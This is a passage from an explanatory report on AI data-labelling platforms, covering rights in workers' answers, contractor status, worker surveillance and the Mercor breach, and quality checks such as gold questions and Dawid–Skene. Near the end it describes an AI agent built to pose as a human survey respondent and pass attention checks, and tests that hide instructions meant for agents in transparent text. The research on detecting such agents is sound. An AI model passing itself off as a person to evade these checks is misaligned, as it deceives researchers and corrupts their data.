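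If she gave the vendor a non-exclusive licence, she still owns the answer and can publish it or license it to a second vendor, subject to any confidentiality agreement. If the licence covers any purpose and allows sublicensing, the vendor can legally resell the answer without paying her. If it covers only tests by the first developer, the resale breaches the licence and she can sue, though an American author must normally register the copyright first.

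The limits a contract places on use therefore matter more than whether it is labelled a licence. The voice actors who sued Lovo had obtained such limits in chat messages, and the judge let that part of their case continue. But the pharmacist would first have to discover the resale, and an ordinary assignment or broad licence doesn't oblige anyone to tell her about it.

New York City's *Model Contract Freelance* (2025) contains an optional clause that would suit her well. The parties choose whether to transfer ownership, copyright or a licence, and write down the permitted uses. The transfer takes effect on final payment. A vendor with 30,000 contractors would reasonably object that it can't keep track of 30,000 sets of permissions.

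### Why buyers want clear title

A buyer has clear title when nobody else can claim the work. Suppose a developer buys 50,000 answers from 2,000 people, and 20 of them keep the right to restrict later uses. The developer would need to find those 20 people's answers before every new use, and removing an answer's influence from a finished model is very difficult. The developer may also want to combine the answers with other data, rewrite them or give them to an outside tester, and asking each author every time would be impractical.

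Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement*, a contract for companies that supply it with services, requires the supplier to assign to Anthropic whatever it develops under the contract. The supplier must also obtain any rights that others hold in that work and have them transferred to Anthropic. A data vendor can meet these terms only if its workers have assigned their rights too. The supplier keeps what it already owned, much as Upwork's freelancers keep their existing tools.

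Ownership also lets a developer stop rivals from using the same answers. Under American law, the owner of a work can sue someone who copies it, but someone with only a non-exclusive licence generally can't.

The buyer's need for clear title is a strong argument for broad and permanent rights, but a weaker one for full ownership. A permanent, irrevocable licence that the buyer could pass on would be enough for training a model. The buyer needs ownership mainly to keep the work exclusive, and it could reasonably pay more for that. Clear title doesn't require the buyer to own work it has rejected. A platform could return the rights to the worker whenever a buyer refuses to pay, without taking away anything the buyer had a fair claim to.

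### When the platform trains its own models

Platforms handle nearly everything that buyers and workers send each other, and some train their own models on it. According to *Upwork's New AI & Data Rules* (Tokmakov, 2025), Upwork's terms have allowed this since 5 January 2026 unless users change a setting. Upwork can use a user's finished work and private messages to train models that serve only that user, for instance by drafting replies in their style. It can use job posts, proposals and other activity to improve the marketplace for everyone.

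Upwork uses the finished work and messages that a client and freelancer exchange only if both have left the setting on. Tokmakov, a lawyer who sells advice to Upwork's clients, recommends that clients also require their freelancers to opt out, though under Upwork's rule the client's own opt-out should be enough.

After a user opts out, Upwork may still train on anything the user shared while the setting was on. No one can opt out of training for fraud detection and safety. Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI process some users' data for Upwork's AI features, but Upwork says its contracts forbid both companies to train on it.

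ConductAtlas's *AI Training License on User Content and Work Product* described Upwork's licence as permanent and irrevocable. The exact wording is uncertain because ConductAtlas later withdrew the clauses it had published when it couldn't find them in its saved copies of the terms. But by Upwork's own account, users who opt out can't withdraw material they have already shared, which has a similar practical effect.

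A client who buys model answers through Upwork can own them and still have allowed Upwork to train on them. The freelancer can also opt out, which protects both parties, but gets no extra payment for staying in. Upwork says freelancers benefit from better features, such as draft proposals and feedback on interviews.

Amazon took broader rights on Mechanical Turk. It could keep the tasks that requesters uploaded and the work they received, and use both to improve its other machine learning products. The same label could therefore help train both the requester's models and Amazon's.

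An older version of Mercor's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to use some interviews to train models for evaluating talent. Applicants may therefore have contributed training data even if Mercor never gave them paid work.

Fiverr has offered sellers a more attractive arrangement. Digital Watch's *New Fiverr AI model offers creative control to freelancers* describes a tool that sellers can train on their own work. Sellers set the price customers pay to use it and own what it generates. It costs them $25 a month, so those with few customers could lose money.

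### Uploading work from past jobs

Some buyers want documents from real jobs, presumably because invented ones are tidier and less varied. In January 2026, OpenAI reportedly asked contractors to upload work from past jobs. According to AI Productivity, the Wall Street Journal reported in April that Mercor was offering to pay professionals for material they had made for previous employers. *Mercor offers to buy people's past work materials to train AI* (Mishra, 2026) describes one such request, for three-dimensional scenes with camera and motion data.

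Much of this material does not belong to the person who made it. If a consultant wrote a market forecast as an employee, her employer was its legal author from the start, and deleting the client's name doesn't change that. A freelancer may have assigned the rights to a client. A confidentiality agreement can also cover a list of prices, even though copyright does not protect the prices themselves.

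Mercor seems to recognise the problem. In a listing reproduced by Katalysia, it asks people to submit documents but refuses any that are confidential, owned by a current or former employer, or copyrighted by someone else. That leaves personal projects and the work of self-employed people who kept their rights. If Mercor enforces the rule strictly, it will have to turn away most of the valuable past work. The listing and the Journal's report may concern different projects.

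The rule leaves the worker to decide who owns a document, which can be a hard legal question. If the consultant gets this wrong and uploads the forecast, her former employer could sue her for breach of contract. It could also sue Mercor and the AI developer for copying the document, because good faith is not a defence to copyright infringement in American law, although it can reduce the damages.

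Mercor could then cite its listing and any warranty the consultant had signed to try to recover its losses from her. She probably couldn't pay them. A warranty from someone who earned a few hundred dollars is poor protection for a company facing a large claim, but trying to enforce it could ruin her. Buying the documents from the employer would avoid the problem, but it would cost more, and many employers would refuse.

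### Contractors on paper

The terms that transfer a worker's rights usually also state that the worker is not an employee. Outlier tells workers in its guidelines to describe themselves only as independent contractors. Under the terms of HumanSignal, another data platform, workers accept liability for whether that classification is correct.

Prolific avoids the language of employment. Under its *Specialized Participant Terms*, "participants" receive "rewards" for "submissions". Britain's Department of Science, Innovation and Technology published its contract with Prolific as *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), and expected to spend £1 million on Prolific's services in the first year. The contract keeps this distinction by excluding participants from the definition of the supplier's staff, so its rules about staff don't apply to them.

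Courts decide whether someone is a contractor by looking at how the work happens, regardless of what the company calls them, and the tests differ between places. In California, a company that treats a worker as a contractor generally has to show that it doesn't control the work, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent business of the same kind. A data vendor may struggle with the second requirement, since its customers pay it to produce data, though it could argue that its business is matching workers with buyers. California also exempts some professions from this test, so a lawyer writing rubrics might have a different status from someone tagging videos on the same site.

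Flexible hours support the vendors' position, as does the fact that many people work for several platforms at once, but other terms support the workers. An undated, older version of Mercor's *Terms of service* barred workers from taking jobs with any client Mercor had introduced them to, during the engagement and for two years afterwards, unless Mercor agreed in writing. It also barred them from negotiating pay directly with those clients. An independent business would not normally accept such limits on finding its own customers. Workers who knew the buyer only as "the client" would also struggle to tell which companies the ban covered.

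### Lawsuits and arbitration

Workers have challenged their status in court. According to the website Techraisal, a complaint against Scale AI alleges that the company misclassified workers on Outlier and failed to pay them properly. Glenn Danas's law firm is suing Mercor and several other data platforms. These suits contain allegations, and the vendors dispute the central claim that they are employers.

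Many workers can't bring a case like this in an ordinary court because they have agreed to arbitration. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whose ruling a court can review only on narrow grounds. Upwork's users must arbitrate disputes with the company, according to ConductAtlas, and so must users who accept Scale AI's website terms. Under the Mechanical Turk agreement, workers could take a small claim to court but had to arbitrate everything else.

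Arbitration has some advantages for workers. Amazon promised to reimburse the fees for claims under $10,000 unless the arbitrator found the claims frivolous, and workers could take part by telephone. The arbitrator could also award an individual the same damages as a court could.

The greater obstacle is the class-action waiver that usually comes with arbitration. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. If a platform underpaid 10,000 workers by $50 each, a class could claim $500,000, enough to justify hiring a lawyer. A worker who has signed a waiver can claim only their own $50, which most people would decide isn't worth pursuing. Law firms sometimes respond by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, which can be expensive for a company that has promised to pay the fees.

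Even a worker who won a claim against Amazon might recover little. The agreement limited the company's liability, as far as the law allowed, to the fees it had earned from that worker's tasks in the previous 12 months.

The Mechanical Turk agreement let either side go to court to stop the misuse of intellectual property. That exception was of little use to workers who had already assigned all their rights. Amazon could also seek a court order if a worker infringed anyone's rights, for example by trying to resell labels already sold to a requester.

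Arbitration clauses don't prevent government agencies from investigating. California also allows workers to sue for labour-law penalties on the state's behalf, and a company can't remove that right entirely by contract. A worker elsewhere may first have to find out which company to claim against. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023, updated July 2024) names the business as Smart Ecosystem, Inc., an affiliate of Scale AI that few Outlier workers are likely to have heard of.

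## What platforms record about workers, and the rights workers have

A data vendor usually controls the answers workers write for it, and it also keeps a file on each worker. The file can include a passport, facial measurements, a recorded interview and screenshots.

### What vendors keep, and why

Outlier, Scale AI's site for skilled data workers, has expanded the personal data it says it may collect from them. In its July 2024 privacy policy, Outlier said it might ask for a driving licence or other official ID, but it did not mention measuring faces. By September 2025 it was telling workers that it and suppliers such as Persona, an identity-checking company, might record them at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter", and use the images to measure their faces.

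Outlier gives fraud as its reason for scanning workers' faces. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for Outlier, Prolific and similar sites. Outlier pays according to what is customary in each country, so a person in a poorer country can earn more by working through a European's account. A passport check at sign-up would not catch an account sold later, so there is a good case for repeating the face scan. The risk of fraud is a weaker reason to keep the face measurements for up to two years after the worker last used the site, as Outlier's policy allows.

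| Record | Main purpose | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents and tax numbers | Proving identity, paying the worker | Enough to open accounts in the worker's name |
| Selfies, face video and face measurements | Catching sold or shared accounts | Features the worker cannot change |
| Recorded interviews | Checking skills and identity | Voice, appearance and career history |
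| Screen images and video | Checking paid time, protecting clients' material | Other tabs, notifications, private messages |
| Clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes | Finding faults on a site, spotting odd behaviour | Pauses, and text the worker typed and deleted |
| Task times and performance scores | Allocating work and calculating pay | Reasons to give someone less work |

Outlier takes screen images only on some projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Outlier's monitoring notice of 19 August 2026, under which a tool captures the screen about once a minute, or about 480 times in eight hours of work, and sometimes records video. Outlier deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it can keep video for 90 days. The tool does not record the webcam, the microphone or keystrokes that don't appear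 on the screen. Outlier can suspend an account or withhold pay because of the tool's automatic detections, in severe cases after a single image.

Records of time and performance affect income more routinely. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) describes a research report on Outlier in which workers said they usually had about 20 minutes for a task and lost half the pay if they overran. The researchers also concluded that an automated system uses data on performance and behaviour to decide who gets which tasks. Outlier says it uses workers' activity to suggest tasks and to find customers the most qualified people.

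Some of this information reaches the client. Outlier's 2024 policy let it share personal details with clients to show that it had confirmed a worker's identity. The 2025 version also allows sharing to match workers with projects, and lists names, locations, education and other CV details. A client can therefore learn who a worker is even when the worker knows the client only by a code name.

### noyb's complaints against Scale AI

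On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb alleges that the company tracks workers unlawfully, puts them through invasive face checks and ignores requests for their data. No regulator has ruled on the complaints. noyb names three partners in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026): the French legal association Intérêt à Agir, the research group DiPLab and Reversing.Works, which analyses the software that gig platforms use.

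Much of the evidence comes from a report that DiPLab and Reversing.Works published on 15 October, based on 35 interviews and a technical analysis. It identified 16 tracking tools. The complaints list up to 19 trackers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises reporting by Reuters. The researchers may have counted differently, or the site may have changed between tests.

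A tracker is code on a web page that sends information about the visitor to another company. A worker's network traffic from 22 May 2026, examined for the Dutch complaint, showed connections to trackers linked with LinkedIn, Google, Fullstory and four other services, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Fullstory makes software that lets a website's owner replay a visit. The French complaint alleges that this software logged cursor movements and keyboard input on Outlier and contacted Fullstory's servers every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session.

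The network traffic is good evidence that these trackers were running, but it doesn't show what each company did with the data. The allegation about keystrokes is more serious, and whether it is true depends on the settings, because replay software can hide what a person types. Carrer also reports that some tools sent data to AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. That could mean that a client was receiving information about workers, or only that Outlier had built a feature on a commercial chatbot.

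Advertising trackers are hard to justify on a page where people work. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb: "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Facebook's owner, Meta, also holds 49% of Scale AI and buys data from it. If a page's address or title identified the project, a Facebook tracker could send Meta information about a competitor's order as well as about the worker, though nobody has shown that this happened.

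According to the complaints about Persona, workers had to submit identity documents and face videos repeatedly without an explanation. Four workers also asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and noyb says none received an answer. This last allegation should be the easiest to settle, because Scale AI's records should show any reply.

noyb also wants regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for DiPLab, told Reuters that workers described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who didn't sleep would have to finish one every seven minutes. Le Bonniec compared this with the delivery company Glovo, which he said Italy's regulator had fined in 2021 over similar game-like incentives.

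The complaints rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 77 lets people complain in the country where they live or work, and Article 80(1) lets a non-profit such as noyb represent them. A company with a main office in the EU normally deals with one lead regulator. According to the complaints, Scale AI has no such office, so the authorities in the four countries can each handle their own case and could reach different conclusions.

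### Scale AI's reply and the question of consent

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices, requires contributors' consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly. Workers switch on the screen recorder themselves. The company also said it does not sell workers' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

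Scale AI is right that it discloses a good deal. The privacy policy for its Outlier platform mentions tracking pixels, face measurements and sharing with advertising networks. But disclosing an advertising tracker in a privacy policy is not enough under EU law, which generally requires a website to get consent before it puts trackers on someone's device, unless they are strictly necessary for the service.

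Popular AI points out that Scale AI's screen-monitoring notice expressly relies on "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, rather than on consent. This legal basis allows a company to use personal data without consent if it has a genuine need that the person's rights don't outweigh. Clicking the browser's screen-sharing button lets the tool record, but Scale AI doesn't treat the click as legal consent. Workers who refuse monitoring can stay on Outlier, but they can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

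Legitimate interests may well justify some screen monitoring, particularly when a project contains a client's secrets, but they are a poor basis for face scans. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify someone unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interests are not on the list. Yet Outlier's policy of September 2025 bases verification on its legitimate interest in reducing fraud, which looks like the weakest point in Scale AI's position.

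The company could argue that workers give explicit consent during the check itself. It would then have to show that workers could refuse, which is difficult if refusing means losing their income. According to the policy, workers may have another way to prove their identity "under certain circumstances". A company that offered the alternative to everyone would have a much better claim to valid consent.

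### The Mercor breach

Mercor's data leaked through LiteLLM, an open-source tool maintained by another organisation that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models. On 24 March 2026, two unauthorised versions of LiteLLM appeared in the public library from which programmers install it, after someone took over a maintainer's account, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. LiteLLM said the attack had probably begun with Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing new versions.

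SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* links the malicious code to the hacking group TeamPCP. Another group, the extortion group Lapsus$, then claimed to have Mercor's data. Mercor confirmed the incident on 1 April. In The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, the company describes itself as one of thousands affected. It hired outside investigators and said it had acted promptly to contain the damage.

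Those first statements confirmed the breach and its connection to LiteLLM, but not how much data the attackers took. The detailed figures come from the attackers and lawsuits. The Next Web (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. It also reports that the data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 current and former contractors and customers.

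The lawsuits add less confirmation than they seem to, because the complaint takes its breakdown of the stolen data from public reporting, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the law firm Hausfeld. A news article that cites the complaint may be repeating other news articles. The Next Web attributes the total of about four terabytes to Mercor itself, but other accounts attribute it to the hackers, who have a reason to exaggerate what they are trying to sell or ransom. The figure of 40,000 could also undercount the people affected, because most contractors outside the United States have no Social Security number.

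If the breakdown is right, the combination is worse than any one item. A thief would have a person's passport and a video of that person talking, which is close to what an identity check requires, and the person could replace the passport but not their face.

Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cites WIRED. Contractors on Meta's projects could therefore lose work as well as have their data exposed. The incident does not seem to have slowed Mercor's growth for long, since its daily payments to contractors roughly doubled between January and August.

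Contractors soon sued. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* reported at least four class actions, with claims including negligence, invasion of privacy and breach of an implied contract. Bindley's *USA* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reported at least seven by 22 April. Some of the complaints challenge how Mercor collected personal data as well as how it lost it. To win damages for negligence, the contractors will probably have to show that Mercor's security was unreasonable, and Mercor can point to the thousands of other companies hit by the same attack. That defence explains how the attackers got in better than it explains why Mercor was storing so many interviews and passports.

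### One vendor for several rivals

*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) names the competitors Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as Mercor's customers. For each client, a vendor may hold the specification, the instructions to workers, the rubrics and tasks that the client's model fails. An intruder who breached one vendor could therefore learn the weaknesses of several rivals' models.

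According to The Next Web, this worried the AI developers more than the loss of personal data did. No one has publicly confirmed that the attackers obtained clients' training material, but the risk exists whether or not they did. Vendors can stop workers from talking about projects and separate the teams that serve different clients, but neither precaution stops an intruder who reaches a shared system.

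A developer could reduce its own exposure by dividing its orders among more vendors, but this would be worse for workers, who would have to give their documents to each one. Ruth Fowler, who worked on four platforms in three months, might have left copies of her ID with all of them. Vendors may also share suppliers, so using several does not always spread the risk.

It would be better for vendors to keep less data. Once a worker has passed an identity check, a vendor could keep the result and delete the passport image, unless tax or other law requires a copy. A vendor that repeats face checks does need to keep something to compare new selfies with while the account is active. But it could delete interviews soon after deciding whether to hire someone, since it has little need for a rejected applicant's interview a year later. It could also store each client's projects on separate systems.

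### Access and objection under EU law

The GDPR protects contractors as well as employees, so data workers in Europe can use it without proving that they are employees. It also covers American companies that monitor people's behaviour in the EU.

Under Article 15, a worker can ask a vendor for a copy of their personal data, and ask why the vendor uses it and who has received it. The vendor normally has a month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. The answer should include performance scores and monitoring records, which could help a worker find out why they stopped getting tasks. Drivers have used the same right against ride-hailing companies. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola to give drivers more information about automated decisions that affected them.

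An access request might identify the hidden client. The EU's top court ruled in 2023, in a case about Austria's postal service, that people can generally demand the names of the actual recipients of their data rather than a description such as "business customers". If Outlier had sent a worker's name and CV to an AI developer, the worker would have a strong argument for learning the developer's name. Outlier could object that the name is a trade secret, and it would have a better case for refusing if it had sent only anonymous answers.

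Article 21 gives people a right to object to how a company uses their data. If the company uses the data for direct marketing, it must stop as soon as the person objects. If it relies on legitimate interests, as Outlier does for screen monitoring, it can continue if it shows compelling reasons that outweigh the person's rights. A worker might therefore be able to stop the advertising but not the screen captures. Even if an objection to the screen captures succeeded, the worker might find no unmonitored projects to work on.

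Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Scale AI reportedly expected to earn $2 billion in 2025, 4% of which would be $80 million. Fines are often far below the maximum, and the money does not go to the workers, who would have to claim compensation separately. Regulators may also struggle to collect a fine from a company without an EU office. Outlier's listed representative in Dublin is a contact for regulators and the public, not a branch with assets to seize.

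### Biometric law in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so a worker's rights depend largely on the state. Illinois has the strongest biometric law. Before a private company scans someone's face there, it must explain in writing why it is doing so and how long it will keep the data, and obtain a written release. It must protect the scan with reasonable care and destroy it once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

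Illinois and Texas both restrict the collection of face scans. People in Illinois can sue over violations themselves and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, while only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law. Californians, including contractors, can ask larger companies to disclose or delete their personal information, subject to exceptions.

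Illinois law is less protective than the GDPR in one respect, because it expressly allows an employer to make signing the release a condition of the job. European regulators are suspicious of consent that a worker can't freely refuse. Whether an Illinois worker has a good claim over a scan may therefore depend on whether the vendor got a signed release. The arbitration clauses and class-action waivers common in platform contracts may also keep such claims out of court.

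### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, adds rules about automated management. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based, and covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides.

The directive should therefore cover many data workers. It applies to a platform if organising paid work by individuals is an essential part of its service and it uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Outlier appears to qualify because of its task queue and automatic detections. A site that only displays freelancers' advertisements probably does not. Upwork and Fiverr are less clear, and whether they qualify may depend on how much they rank sellers, supervise the work and restrict accounts.

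Platforms covered by the directive may not use automated systems to process workers' private conversations or data about their emotional state, or collect data when they are neither working nor offering to work. Screen captures that include a private message could violate the rule on private conversations. The directive also forbids searching a database of faces to identify someone. It allows a platform to compare a worker's selfie with an earlier picture of the same worker, if the check is otherwise lawful, so it would not end the kind of verification Persona does.

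A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The worker can demand an explanation and ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to answer. Self-employed workers have these rights too. The rights would make a large difference on sites that remove workers without telling them, and they would limit what Outlier could do based on one automatically flagged image.

The directive also requires a legal presumption of employment where the facts show that a platform controls and directs the work. The platform then has to prove that the worker is self-employed. National law determines which facts count. A vendor could point to workers' freedom to choose their hours, while workers could point to the time limits, monitoring and penalties.

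Because a directive binds governments first, workers generally can't enforce it directly against a private company if their country has missed the deadline, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. Older national laws on gig work may not help much either. Spain's 2021 "rider law", for example, applies its presumption of employment to delivery couriers but not to people who rank chatbot answers.

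### The International Labour Organization

Most data workers live outside the EU. In June 2025, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, decided to draw up a convention and an accompanying recommendation on platform work. It scheduled the final negotiations for its June 2026 conference. The 2025 draft covered online work as well as work in a particular place, which matters to someone in Nairobi labelling images for a company in San Francisco.

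A convention binds only the countries that ratify it. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so no text from the June 2026 conference could bind any country before mid-2027. A recommendation is non-binding guidance. Ratification by Kenya or the Philippines would give local workers more legal protection, but their governments would still have to enforce the rules against vendors that may have no local office.

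## How platforms check quality, and how the checks fail

A data vendor usually can't compare each label with the right answer, because it wouldn't need to buy labels if it already had the right answers. Platforms therefore test workers on a few tasks, compare them with one another, or pay someone to read a sample of the work. These checks are fairly good at catching people who guess, but much worse at catching people who paste the task into a chatbot.

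### Entry tests

Many platforms make workers pass a qualification test before they can take paid tasks. The test shows what a worker could do on one occasion, perhaps with help from a chatbot or a friend.

Buyers on crowdwork marketplaces can also screen workers by their track record. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recruited only Mechanical Turk workers with at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Still, about 84% of the 49 people who took their basic survey appeared to have used AI to write answers. An approval rate is the share of a worker's past work that buyers accepted, and buyers can accept work without reading it.

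### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer that a platform secretly mixes in with the real ones. An expert might label 200 pictures in advance, and the software includes one in every batch of ten. Workers who get too many wrong lose access to the job.

Suppose a platform uses ten yes-or-no gold questions and requires eight correct answers. Someone who guesses at random passes about 5.5% of the time, because 56 of the 1,024 equally likely answer sequences contain at least eight correct answers. Someone who pastes every question into a chatbot that is right 90% of the time passes about 93% of the time.

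| Worker | Passes with 8 of 10 right | Passes with 16 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser, right 50% of the time | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Honest worker, right 75% of the time | 53% | 41% |
| Chatbot user, right 90% of the time | 93% | 96% |

Doubling the length of the test almost eliminates the guesser's chance of passing but slightly raises the chatbot user's. It also fails more of the honest workers of middling ability. The test works as intended, since the chatbot user really is more accurate, but the buyer can't tell from the result whether a person made the judgment.

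Real chatbot users are often less thorough than this example assumes. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question to check that people had read a paragraph. All three chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly, but only 67% of suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of everyone else. The researchers think some people pasted AI text into the answer boxes and then clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions. A simple check can still catch those people, but not someone who consults the chatbot for every question.

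Gold questions had weaknesses even before chatbots. Workers can recognise a question that keeps reappearing and tell others the answer. If the expert's answer is wrong, the platform penalises workers who answer correctly. Some tasks, such as choosing the better of two birthday poems, have no answer key.

### Majority votes

Platforms can also give the same task to several people and take the most common answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which five people label each text independently and a label counts if at least three choose it.

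If five workers independently answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. That is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (26.4%), exactly four (39.6%) and all five (23.7%). Voting helps because independent workers seldom make the same mistake on the same item.

If all five workers copy a chatbot that is right 75% of the time, their answers are identical, and the majority is right only 75% of the time. Three copiers are enough to have this effect, because they outvote the other two workers. With two copiers and three equally accurate independent workers, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

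The buyer may not notice anything wrong. Five independent workers of this ability would all agree on only about 24% of items, while five copiers would agree on every item, so a buyer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the copiers.

Voting is also less useful when workers' answers are unstable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent workers from human feedback data, which reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The result doesn't show which set of verdicts was better.

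### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote gives a careless worker as much influence as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that avoids this, originally for combining doctors' assessments of patients. It estimates the true labels and each worker's error rates together, so it doesn't need an answer key.

Each worker gets a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. Someone labelling street scenes might often overlook cyclists but never report one who isn't there, for instance. The software then works in steps:

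1. It makes a first guess at the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. It treats those guesses as correct and calculates how often each worker made each kind of mistake.
3. It uses these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every item.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the software estimates that Ana is right 95% of the time and that Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Ana labels a picture "cyclist" and the other two label it "no cyclist". If both labels are equally common, the odds that the picture shows a cyclist are (0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (0.40 ÷ 0.60) × (0.40 ÷ 0.60), or about 8.4 to 1. The method therefore gives an 89% probability that Ana is right, even though the other two outvoted her.

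The method can even use labels from a worker who misread the instructions and reversed every one, because labels that are nearly always wrong are as informative as labels that are nearly always right.

But the standard method assumes that workers make mistakes independently, so it can fail badly when they copy from the same source. If three of five workers copy the same chatbot, the first majority vote always matches the chatbot. In step 2, the software estimates the copiers' error rate as zero, and in step 3 it gives their answer almost all the weight. If the chatbot is right 75% of the time, an equally accurate independent worker will agree with it on only about 63% of yes-or-no items. The software will use that figure as its estimate of the worker's accuracy and give their answers too little weight.

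Adding gold questions, which have known answers, would help catch workers who copy from one another, because they would all get the same ones wrong. A platform could miss this if it looked only at each worker's score, so it should also check whether workers make the same mistakes.

### Human review and time tracking

Workers seldom write identical demonstrations or rubrics, so platforms can't check them simply by counting votes. They pay reviewers to read the work instead, and a reviewer may know less than the writer. A former Outlier worker with business expertise told the Communications Workers of America that a reviewer who lacked it had marked their answer down. Managers often discouraged appeals, which took time, and advised workers to raise their average by submitting more good work.

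According to the same study, raters working on Google's Gemini could once skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge. In late 2024 Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This probably gets more tasks finished, but a rater may miss a serious error in the parts they don't understand.

Reviewers can recognise some AI writing. Two researchers on Xu and Malkin's project judged which answers looked AI-generated, and 80% of the people they suspected had also pasted text in a suspicious pattern or admitted using AI. But these people had made little effort to hide their AI use. A worker could make it harder to spot by asking the chatbot for a shorter, less polished answer.

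Time tracking is supposed to catch people who rush. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect data online. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 64% named unusually fast completion as a sign. But a minimum completion time would have missed many of the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study. They took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant.

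Keystroke records are more useful because they show whether a paragraph appeared gradually or all at once. They also capture much more about the worker, which is one of noyb's objections to Outlier.

### How often workers use chatbots

Researchers began measuring AI use by crowdworkers soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid people on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract. They trained a detector on human summaries from before ChatGPT and on ChatGPT summaries. Depending on how strict they made it, the detector flagged 15 to 21 of the 46 new summaries (33% to 46%). It flagged none of the five that workers had typed without pasting anything, which suggests that false positives were rare. The sample was small and the task was unusually easy to give to a chatbot, so the result is mainly of historical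 interest.

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that could complete whole surveys without human help (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*). He gave the agent an invented age, income and education and had it remember its earlier answers. It typed one letter at a time, with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. One question told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

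Westwood's experiment shows that such fraud is possible but doesn't show that it is common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood's paper and two follow-ups exaggerated the danger by confusing separate risks. One member of this group works for Prolific and another has advised it, so the group has a conflict of interest, but later measurements partly support its argument.

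In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person. They kept the five that real people rarely failed and AI agents often failed. One contained instructions in transparent text, which an agent reads and a person can't see. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. The figure was 6% on Prolific, 14% on Clickworker, and 41% among Mechanical Turk workers recruited through the service CloudResearch.

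The tests failed to detect a custom-built agent whose designer knew all of them, but the agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

Xu and Malkin looked for people who pasted AI text into their answers, not people who left the whole survey to an agent. In July and August 2025 they suspected 8% of 50 participants on Prolific of doing so, about a tenth of the rate on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect organised fraud, since 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses.

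Estimates of LLM use based on copying and pasting alone are much less reliable. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot on Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, but some may have been looking up a word or rearranging their own sentences.

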